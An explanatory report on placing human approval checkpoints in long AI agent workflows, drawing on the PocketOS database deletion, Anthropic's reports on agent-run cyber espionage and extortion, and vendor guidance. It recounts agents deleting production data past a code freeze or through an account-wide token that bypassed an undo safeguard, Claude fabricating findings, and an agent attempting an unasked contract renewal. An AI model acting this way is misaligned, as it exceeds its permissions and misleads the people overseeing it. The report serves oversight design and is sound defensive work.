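# Where human approval belongs in long AI agent workflows, and what attackers' choices show

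## What a checkpoint is and what it must do to work

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. It can read files, run commands, query databases and send messages, often for hours without further human instructions. Whoever starts such a run has to decide where a person must approve the next step before the agent continues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every step is impossible in long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Choosing those points is the hard part. A checkpoint is any point where a person or an automated check can stop or change what the agent does.

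Three groups have had to decide where to place checkpoints. Malicious operators direct an agent to do harm, as the group behind a 2025 espionage campaign did. Authorised red teams test an organisation's security by attacking its systems with its consent, under written limits on targets, methods and timing called rules of engagement. Ordinary deployers use agents for legitimate work, and many automate without a human check. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built with the automation tool n8n and found a person between the model's output and the resulting action in only 2.78% of them.

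### How an agent works through a long task

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or often the "harness"), turns that text into actions, supplies tools, keeps a memory between steps and gives the model its next piece of work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes the core as a loop in which the model receives the current state of the work, retrieves what it needs, plans, acts through a tool and observes the result before starting again. For larger jobs, a planning agent may break the goal into parts and hand them to subagents, each with its own tools and permissions. The scaffold also caps steps, cost and running time, because a loop without limits can go on indefinitely.

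A database migration, which changes how or where a company stores its data, is a harmless example. Neon, a database hosting company, publishes a walkthrough in which a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a column that records when each row was created. The agent lists the tables and looks at a few rows. It makes the change on a temporary branch, a separate copy of the database, and queries the copy to check that the change worked. Then it asks whether to apply the change to production, the live database. The user agrees, and the agent applies the change and removes the copy.

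In a longer job, a company leaves an agent to work overnight moving ten years of customer records from an old database to a new one. The work has five phases: list the old tables, write a plan, rehearse the move on a copy, switch the live application to the new database, and delete the old one. Subagents each take a group of tables. By morning the log holds several hundred commands, nearly all of them routine, and the final deletion is the only one that can't be undone.

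### The kinds of checkpoint

An engineer at that company could step in at six kinds of point.

| Checkpoint | Where it falls in the migration | What the engineer has to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan approval | Before the agent touches anything | The intended steps, without the exact commands |
| Action prompt | Before a single command runs | That command and whatever context comes with it |
| Phase gate | Between the rehearsal and the switch to the live database | The results of the rehearsal |
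| Referral of exceptions | When the agent or an automated check meets records that fit no column | The question that the agent or the check has raised |
| Live watch with power to stop | Throughout the run | A stream of activity as it happens |
| Review afterwards | Once the run has ended | The full log and the finished database |

None of these positions lets a reviewer see everything. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one command, while a person who sees every command may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. In the migration, the plan might correctly call for deleting the old database, but the agent might still put the wrong database name in the command. The person approving the plan cannot catch that error because the command does not exist yet.

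Checkpoints also differ in who or what triggers them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes reviews that designers fix in advance, reviews that an agent requests when it is uncertain, and reviews that the orchestrator (the component coordinating the agents) starts when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. Reviews requested by an agent depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so a confident mistake won't trigger one.

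*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an analysis of AI in software security, distinguishes three roles by how closely a person follows the work. A person *in* the loop approves each action, a person *on* the loop sets bounds beforehand and can halt the run, and a person *out of* the loop learns of the actions afterwards, if at all. The paper argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether the term means being in the loop or on it.

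A deployer can mix them. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones run with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for explicit approval. In the migration, reading a table would fall in the lowest tier and deleting the old database in the highest.

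### Four conditions

A checkpoint in a workflow constrains the outcome only if the harmful action passes through it, the checkpoint comes before the harm, the reviewer recognises the problem, and a refusal stays in effect.

The first condition failed in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, as reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab gives the cloud provider's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the blog of Railway, which hosted the database. A user who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's programming interface, through which other software sends it commands, carried out the same deletion immediately, with no undo. The agent found an access token on the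 user's machine, valid for the whole account, and used the programming interface, so the dashboard's safeguard was working but did not apply.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design to prevent this kind of bypass. The system checks that every route through a workflow to an irreversible action passes through the right approval, and it keeps the credential for that action in a separate component that the agent can't reach. Much of the protection depends on this separation, because an agent that holds the credential can skip the approval, and coding agents typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach. In early tests, the checker rejected synthetic plans in which the team had removed or misplaced an approval, but the team has not compared the design with an approval system in real use.

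The clearest thinking on timing comes from people who guard nuclear sites. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a course text from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines a "critical detection point" as the last alarm on an intruder's route that still leaves the guards enough time to arrive. In a training exercise from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the intrusion takes 130 seconds and the guards need 50 to arrive. An alarm at the building door leaves them 75 seconds, but one that sounds when the intruders are already opening containers leaves only 35, so the guards come too late.

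The same arithmetic applies to agents, with shorter times. A person watching a live feed is unlikely to understand and stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking for approval only after an irreversible act as "notification rather than control". But the available time depends on the system the agent acts on as well as on the reviewer. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, so a person who reads the log the next morning can now reverse one and prevent lasting harm.

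*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides recognition into three parts: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Suppose the migration has silently dropped a month of records. The engineer can't tell this from a request that reads "delete old customer database?", but could if the request showed the number of records in both databases, provided the engineer compared them. On a long run, the agent can do more than a user can follow, as *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) observes. Attention also fades with repetition, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

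Sources disagree about what an approval request should contain. AWS recommends including the agent's reasoning so that the reviewer can decide quickly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, because people who read the recommendation first tend to adopt its assumptions. The second design is slower, but it seems better for a deletion, where the whole reason for asking a reviewer is to get an independent judgement.

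The last condition distinguishes a rule that software enforces from an instruction that the model may fail to follow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts a 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a live production database although its user had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing in the software blocked the command. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that written instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the surrounding software applies permission rules that determine what it can do. A rule that denies an action blocks it in every mode, including the mode that skips approval prompts.

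An approval or refusal can also fail to control what the agent does in less obvious ways. The agent may alter a script after the engineer has approved it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore tie each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact item reviewed, so that any later change voids the approval. If the engineer doesn't answer and the scaffold proceeds anyway, the checkpoint has only delayed the action. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. Stopping a run midway can also leave a migration half finished, with customer records split between two databases. The draft of the European Union's AI Act that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) analyses asks for a stop procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state".

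### Multiplying the four

Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, reviewed safety cases from British industry for a government laboratory. A complete layer of protection has to "detect – think – do", but people who vouched for operators' checks often considered only the detecting.

Since a checkpoint needs all four conditions at once, the chance that it prevents a given harm is a product:

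P(prevention) = P(path) × P(time) × P(recognition) × P(enforcement)

Each factor is the probability that its condition holds given that the earlier conditions hold. P(recognition), for example, counts only the cases in which the request reached the reviewer in time. The factors therefore do not have to be independent of one another. The Sandia text uses a similar calculation for nuclear sites, multiplying the probability that guards interrupt an intruder by the probability that they then overcome the intruder.

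Take 100 migrations in which the agent is about to delete the old database while the new one still lacks a month of records. There is a phase gate before the deletion. Three of the four rates here are invented for illustration. In 20 runs the agent reaches the database by another credential and never meets the gate, which leaves 80. In 5% of those the request arrives too late, which leaves 76. For the engineer's performance, a rough benchmark comes from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which puts the failure rate of an operator's action at typically 1 in 10 demands and at best 1 in 100. At 1 in 10, the engineer catches the problem in about 68 runs. If the refusal then holds 95% of the time, the gate prevents the loss in 65 runs out of 100:

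0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65

The engineer's review misses 10% of dangerous requests, but the company loses data in 35% of the runs. Training the engineer to match HSE's best figure would raise prevention from 65% to 71%. Removing the stray credential, without improving the engineer's review, would raise it to 81%. If the engineer approves out of habit and notices only 3 problems in 10, prevention falls to 22%.

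The Sandia text requires both factors in the formula to come from the same scenario. Approval checkpoints need the same care, because a recognition rate from a laboratory study with ten requests is weak evidence of the rate at the three-hundredth request of a night's work. The text also rates a site by its weakest route, because an intruder can choose which route to take. An agent that errs by accident doesn't choose its route that way, but the PocketOS agent ended up on the unprotected route without anyone steering it there. This is a reason to give the weakest route more weight than its share of ordinary traffic would suggest, even for accidental errors.

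### Whom a checkpoint protects

The calculation assumes that the person at the checkpoint wants to prevent the harm. That is often true, and one checkpoint then protects several parties. Computing reported that the PocketOS deletion wiped out months of consumer data and caused a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the database. Those consumers had no part in deciding what the agent could do, but PocketOS would have refused the deletion for its own sake, and that would have protected them too.

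The approver's interests can also differ from those of the people an action would harm. An engineer who is behind schedule may accept a risk of data loss that falls mostly on customers. A malicious operator wants the harm, so the checkpoint does nothing to protect the victim. The operator may review the agent's work carefully for errors, wasted effort or signs that the attack has been detected, but this protects only the operator. If "recognition" means seeing an action as one to refuse, that factor is zero, which makes the product zero however good the other three factors are.

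Protection for other people therefore has to come from a checkpoint that someone other than the operator controls. That can be the company that provides the model, the owner of the systems the agent touches, or a host that delays every deletion by 48 hours, no matter who orders it. In an authorised red team, the client owns the systems at risk and sets limits that bind the testers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for people affected by someone else's agent to have notice, a way to contest what happened and an institution that answers for it, none of which an approval button on the operator's screen provides.

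## Where malicious operators kept a human in the loop

No regulator or customer requires a malicious operator to supervise an agent, so the operator alone decides when to step in. The most detailed public account of those decisions is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it labels GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its term for actors that misuse AI.)

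The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently, while people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort.

### The espionage campaign, phase by phase

People built the scaffold. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the hardest part of the system. Once it was built, an operator entered a target and clicked a button, and the agents took over.

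The agents started with reconnaissance, finding out what systems each organisation ran and where those might be weak. They worked on several targets in parallel with almost no human guidance, then reported what they had found.

Next the agents looked for weaknesses, prepared an attack, tested whether it would work and wrote up the result. An operator read the write-up and approved the exploitation, or break-in. This approval is a phase gate at an escalation point, a moment when an agent is about to gain new access or do something hard to undo. According to Anthropic's written account, it was the only authorisation the phase required. Klein told CyberScoop there was also an earlier one, when a person reviewed the list of systems before Claude began testing them. In both accounts, the agents had probed the target before anyone approved the break-in.

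Inside a network, the agents collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened. Anthropic gives two slightly different accounts of how much of this needed human permission. Its overview lists the use of stolen credentials to move through a network among the decisions people made. In its narrower description of the phase itself, people reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", while the agents tried credentials elsewhere on their own. If the narrower version is right, one approval could cover many moves from machine to machine.

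The agents had the most freedom when collecting data. In Anthropic's worked example, the agent logs in to a database, extracts account records, sets up lasting access, downloads the results, sorts them by value and writes a summary. An operator approves the "final exfiltration targets", meaning the data the group will take, only after these steps. The operator can still decide the scope of the theft and what to keep, but the approval comes too late to protect the victim, because the agent has already copied the records and has a way back in.

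The agents also documented their work throughout, so that operators could resume after a break or hand a target to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

In its shorter announcement of the report, Anthropic estimates that humans were involved at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Four of these concern the target, the break-in, the credentials and the data. A "campaign" seems to mean the work against one target, since operators began each by entering a target. If so, thirty campaigns run to the end would have required 120 to 180 decisions. The actual number was probably much lower, because most campaigns never reached the later decision points.

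### Minutes of review for hours of work

Anthropic published timings for two stretches of work. The ratio of human review time to agent work time roughly measures how little supervision there was.

| Stretch of work | Agent | Human | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 2 ÷ 240 ≈ 0.8% | 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 17% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 5 ÷ 360 ≈ 1.4% | 20 ÷ 120 ≈ 17% |

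The full range of about 1% to 17% comes from pairing the quickest review with the longest run and the slowest review with the shortest run, and those pairs may never have occurred. If longer runs took longer to review, pairing the quickest review with the shortest run and the slowest review with the longest run gives 3% to 6%, or two to three and a half minutes of review for each hour of agent work.

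Anthropic presents both timings as examples, so they are not averages over the campaign. The one to four hours include work before and after the approval, because the agent kept exploring after the break-in. The minutes of human work leave out building the scaffold, choosing targets and any checking that operators did outside Claude.

That last omission could be large. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. Anthropic says this forced the operators into "careful validation of all claimed results". Ten minutes is a short time to check four hours' work carefully, so either the operators did much of their checking elsewhere or they checked less than that phrase suggests. The estimate that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort fits the first explanation better, although Anthropic does not explain how it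 measured effort. Klein told CyberScoop that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

### What outsiders can check

All of this rests on one company's reading of its own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations recognise the same attackers on their own systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. Klein replied, also in CyberScoop, that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with firms and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders without such agreements still cannot tell whether the campaign reached them too.

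Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but listed what remained unknown, including how often humans had to intervene and how reliable the outputs were. Anthropic has given only its estimate of four to six human decisions, without a breakdown. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and doubted the 80 to 90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement a day later, changing the peak rate from thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

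These objections cast more doubt on the reported number of human checkpoints than on their existence. The critics mostly suspect that Anthropic exaggerated the model's autonomy, and if it did, people stepped in more often than four to six times. A company that wanted to market the power of its model would also have little reason to invent human approvals.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group had little reason to use a prominent American model, where the provider was likely to notice it, and that she suspected the group wanted to be seen. If she is right and the campaign was partly a demonstration, its checkpoints are a weaker guide to how such a group works when it wants to stay hidden.

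### The extortionist who delegated more

Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. This one operator may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

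By November, Anthropic was contrasting this case with GTG-1002, saying that here humans "remained very much in the loop directing operations". That is hard to reconcile with its August account, in which Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to set the size of the ransom. The operator had supplied a file of preferred methods, but it served only as guidance. The report also includes a simulated session summary in which the operator had disabled confirmations, which would mean that no prompts to approve actions interrupted the work.

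Both descriptions can be true if one use of "in the loop" refers to how often a person is in contact with an agent and the other to which decisions that person keeps. The extortionist seems to have been present through much of each intrusion, giving Claude goals and getting help in real time, but left it to decide what to steal and how much to demand. GTG-1002's operators stepped in a handful of times but chose the data themselves.

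### The 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and warns that they are not typical misuse. According to the report, agents carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations, while humans set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Elsewhere, the report adds that humans decided how to make money from the results, but it does not list approval before the break-in among the human tasks.

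GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A person made each targeting decision. Day to day, the human operator mainly revised the written instructions that drove the group's automated workflows, while scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and collected victims' files with nobody involved. One group can therefore supervise some work closely and leave other work unsupervised, because it sets the level of supervision for each workflow separately. Revising the instructions is also a form of control, and it affects every later run rather than a single action.

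GTG-10007 consisted of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about fifty organisations. Their agents searched security products for unknown weaknesses around the clock, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible weaknesses in a month. Another thirteen agents gathered material from public websites on a schedule, with no human in the loop. The reconnaissance agents began with sectors that people had chosen, then added targets after each round based on what they found. The choice of target was therefore partly automatic, although Anthropic counts it among the decisions that humans kept. The operators built workflows, used the output, and took part directly once an intrusion was under way.

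In a single operation, the Russian-speaking criminal GTG-50020 ran two attack workflows under different supervision. In the one that Anthropic calls human-directed, the operator kept a file for each target that set the scope of the work. Agents looked for ways in, re-tested the ones they found, added those that worked to a report and moved on to the next target. In the unsupervised workflow, agents searched live systems for weaknesses and exploited them in the same run, without the approval gate that GTG-1002's operators had placed between those two steps.

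Anthropic does not mention an approval before exploitation in the human-directed workflow either. The human directed the scope, which makes the checkpoint closer to plan approval than to a phase gate. Anthropic also does not say which workflow broke into more systems, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the extra direction was worth the operator's time.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, gave agents a broad goal, such as getting data with a stolen credential, and left the specifics to them. These operators often did not understand the systems they had entered, so they could not have judged individual actions. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. But Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found, so less supervision did not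 always mean more damage.

The 2026 report is easier to check than the previous one. Anthropic published indicators for many of the cases and cited a July 2026 Microsoft report describing a method that GTG-20006 used. Outsiders can use this material to confirm that an operation existed and what equipment it ran on, but not who approved what, because that evidence is in the operators' exchanges with Claude.

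In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described an actor with suspected links to China that ran agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents explored the targets' systems and confirmed weaknesses with minimal human oversight, work that GTG-1002 also left to its agents. Google does not report a break-in. It says AI lets attackers keep their people for the "higher-order strategic elements" of a campaign.

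A second Google case shows the opposite pattern. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems before assembling a group of agents there. The agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled technical problems without an operator. The attacker had passed the main escalation point before the agents started.

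### Influence, surveillance and fraud

In influence operations, human approval tends to come just before publication. Anthropic linked one covert campaign aimed at Iranians to an exiled opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran. A shared agent produced material without a person directing each session, but a committee approved content, and correctors passed work up to managers. At several Russian state media outlets, staff used Claude as a sub-editor in newsrooms that already had professional editors. These checkpoints probably reflect how the organisations already worked more than any judgement about AI.

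In other influence operations, people gave their input at the start. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who tried to turn Americans against data centres. They asked ChatGPT for particular comic strips and comments, and specified the point the comments should stress. A lone operator in Bangladesh automated far more, using one program to prompt Claude for fabricated news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, and another script to schedule the finished videos well in advance. Anthropic says the operation ran with minimal human oversight after setup.

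OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers combine AI with older tools and may use different models at different stages. In all these cases, the provider may therefore have seen only part of the workflow, and an approval given over the phone or in another company's product would not appear in its logs.

In one surveillance case in Anthropic's report, an operator aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit informants in Syria without knowing Arabic. The operator took part in the exchanges but was poorly placed to judge them. Claude drafted the messages and translated the replies as they came in. The operator also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and check the messages for dialect and military vocabulary, so the model was reviewing its own work. In a separate Chinese operation, an automated pipeline turned 15 to 30 or more news articles a day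 into government briefings. Some briefings recommended action against dissidents that only a state could take, so the most important decision fell to officials after the agent had finished.

The largest fraud case involved a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. They sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of roughly two a second. The company behind the apps also hired real people, mainly to make video calls and persuade users that the profiles were genuine. When these workers wrote to a user, a model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. Tapping a reply stopped Claude from sending an automatic one, but the personas could keep writing without a worker tapping anything.

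### The cases by checkpoint

In the cyber cases, people appear most often at the start, choosing the target, and at the end, judging the result. GTG-1002 is the only case with a documented human approval between finding a weakness and using it. That may be partly because Anthropic wrote more about GTG-1002, which had its own report, while the later operations share one. An empty cell in the table means the published accounts give no clear example.

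| Decision | A person made it | Agents or scripts went ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which target to pursue | Chinese espionage (GTG-1002); Russian espionage (GTG-20006); GTG-50020's human-directed workflow | GTG-10007, once people had chosen the starting sectors |
| Whether to break in | GTG-1002; Google's credential theft case, where the attacker broke in before using agents | GTG-50020's unsupervised workflow |
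| Whether to use stolen credentials | GTG-1002, at least for sensitive systems | GTG-20006's scheduled jobs |
| Which data to take or keep | GTG-1002, after the agent had downloaded it | The 2025 extortion case (GTG-2002) |
| What to do during a live intrusion | GTG-2002, in setting goals; GTG-10007 | ShinyHunters affiliates, once the operator had set a goal |
| Whether to publish or send a message | The committee in the Iranian opposition campaign; Russian state media editors | The Bangladeshi news operation; the dating apps' AI personas |
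| Whether to act on a finished briefing | Officials who received the Chinese surveillance briefings | |

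## The view that approval belongs at a few escalation points

The espionage group GTG-1002 reserved human approval for when an agent was about to break in, use sensitive credentials or decide what to steal. Companies that sell agent platforms for ordinary business recommend asking for approval at similar points, although they expect the approver to refuse harmful actions as well as unproductive ones. They argue that reviewers have limited attention, most actions are routine, and the serious risks arise at the few points where an agent gains access, spends money, or publishes or deletes something.

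Suppose an engineer has 40 minutes to review the 400 commands an agent will run in an overnight database migration. Reviewing every command leaves six seconds for each. If only five could do lasting damage, the engineer can spend eight minutes on each of those and let the rest run without review. This approach depends on knowing in advance which five those are.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* opens with the same reasoning, that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy without limits. AWS recommends pausing an agent only where human judgement changes the outcome.

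Some experimental evidence supports concentrating human attention on fewer cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues in which people reviewed only the cases that an automated monitor had flagged. The share of misbehaviour caught rose by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment used staged covert misbehaviour, so the gain may not carry over to everyday software work. Jarmak also recommends placing checkpoints where intervention can still change the result. She found four sources that support the general direction of this rule, but rates none of them as strong.

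That rule therefore rests mostly on an argument about timing. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call for human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. The right moment can be much earlier than the final action. Jarmak points out that if failures begin when a plan grows unnoticed beyond its original scope, waiting for the finished work makes them hard to correct.

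Several platform makers have built something like this. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) survey them in the report on managing agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, asks before actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject a proposed action. Microsoft told the US standards agency NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a human reviewer. Bengio and colleagues also say that an agent's developers should use data on its performance to decide when approval requirements can be relaxed.

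These companies also gain commercially when their agents interrupt less, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But interruptions can also reduce safety. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed tools.

### An invoice agent and an unexpected contract

OpenAI illustrates the design with an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The company may permit both the vendor and the amount, so a check on payments alone would let the renewal through. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

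An employee would probably recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing serves its task and attempt the payment. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for anything that creates a new commitment. Routine invoices would still go through without that approval.

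To build such a system, designers first list what the agent can do and sort the actions by impact and reversibility. AWS's three tiers amount to *act*, *notify* and *ask*. One way to apply them to the invoice agent would be:

| Action | Tier | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare an invoice with the purchase order | Act | It changes nothing |
| Pay an invoice that a person has approved, within a set limit | Act | A person has already made the decision |
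| Put a mismatched invoice on hold | Notify | Staff can easily lift the hold, but the vendor may complain |
| Change a vendor's bank details | Ask | Later payments would go to the new account |
| Renew the signing subscription | Ask | It commits the company to a contract |

The second row shows why reversibility alone can't determine the tier. A bank transfer is hard to recall, and AWS lists financial transactions among the actions that need stricter approval. The routine payment can still proceed because someone has already approved that invoice, whereas nobody has approved the renewal.

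AWS is inconsistent about small changes. In its guidance on tiers, it lets low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, but in its guidance on critical decisions, it recommends one reviewer even for "low-risk writes". A coding agent edits files all day, so applying the stricter version literally would bring back the flood of requests that AWS warns about.

AWS's solution is standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a specific pattern once and later actions that match it proceed without a new request. AWS says each standing approval should cover a particular command, form of input or resource, and reviewers should be able to revoke it. High-risk actions should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. AWS advises against ever issuing a blanket approval for all future actions of one type, because that would remove human oversight from the whole type.

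Tencent applies this approach in its coding agent, CodeBuddy, a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). CodeBuddy reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command, which can do far more than edit a file, can be permanent for a project or command. Tencent relies on an automatic check to make CodeBuddy ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier.

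In AWS's tiered design, fixed rules in ordinary software decide which tier each proposed action belongs to. Text planted in an invoice could mislead a language model that reads the same invoices as the agent, causing it to rate a dangerous action as harmless. A model may offer an opinion, but the rules make the final decision. They can take account of circumstances such as the time of day, the frequency of requests or recent anomalies. Automated filters also reject anything that company policy forbids, so reviewers see mainly the ambiguous cases.

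### The request and the person who answers it

A request that reads "allow the agent to use the payment service?" names a familiar service but doesn't mention the contract. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination. For the renewal, that would mean stating that the agent is about to sign and pay for a contract, and listing the vendor, period, price and payment account.

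AWS would add the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences. IMDA prefers a short, clear request with extras such as a risk rating or confidence score, and warns that long logs are hard to decipher. A short request that links to the full record would satisfy both. IMDA also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, which is a reason to put the facts of the action above the agent's account of them.

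The wording of the question also matters. Jarmak notes that a reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box, and she prefers questions that require specific evidence. For the renewal, the request could ask who agreed the contract's terms, which the reviewer would have to find out. IMDA similarly suggests having the reviewer write a justification before approving or rejecting a high-risk action.

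The right approver depends on the action. AWS allows for one reviewer, several, or approval through a separate channel, depending on the risk. If the clerk who supervises the invoice agent can approve invoices but not sign contracts, someone else has to approve the renewal. Jarmak argues that the approver must be able to reject the work, ask for more evidence, narrow its scope or let it resume. Naming a person without those powers "assigns accountability without control". The approver also needs to understand the subject. IMDA gives the example of people who generate software by describing it to an agent and may lack the engineering knowledge to judge the result.

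### When nobody answers

If an approval request arrives on a Friday evening, the agent could wait indefinitely. AWS therefore sets a deadline, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a safe default applies, which usually means blocking the action. IMDA likewise recommends denying the action when human supervisors are unreachable.

Blocking an action can disrupt work. In the invoice example, the subscription might lapse over the weekend and processing might stop until Monday. That is tolerable because staff can renew on Monday, but in an emergency the delay could do more harm than the action. Jarmak would allow a bypass in emergencies, provided the system records who used it, why, how far it extended, what evidence they had and what follow-up it requires.

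Designers must also decide what stops while the request is pending. The sensible compromise is to pause only the renewal and whatever depends on it. If the agent carried on with that work, a refusal might come too late to prevent the consequences, but stopping everything would hold up hundreds of unrelated invoices. Approvals can also become outdated. If the vendor raises its price before the answer arrives, the system should reject the old approval and ask again.

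None of this helps if the agent can reach the action some other way, as in the PocketOS deletion. Jarmak describes building a human-approval queue for decisions her agents were not allowed to make. An audit found paths around it, and some scripts kept running when a required component was missing. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For payments, that means the payment system itself should enforce the threshold, whatever the agent or its scaffold does.

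Finally, the deployer checks whether reviewers still consider each action before approving it. AWS logs who decided, when and on what. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. They may equally mean that the agent rarely proposes anything wrong, so the deployer should treat these numbers as a reason to look closer, not as proof that a reviewer is careless.

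### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's framework is the closest of the official documents to the platform makers' view. It is voluntary. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 and updated it in June. It asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries" that need human approval, and suggests four triggers:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
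- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, payments and sent messages;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's assigned work;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price.

The third trigger depends on what the agent does during a run, so designers can't set every approval point in advance. IMDA therefore pairs human approval with automated monitoring. It also describes X0PA, a recruitment software company whose agents help assess candidates. Recruiters still decide whom to shortlist and whom to select, and X0PA trains them to notice when an agent has misread an unconventional career.

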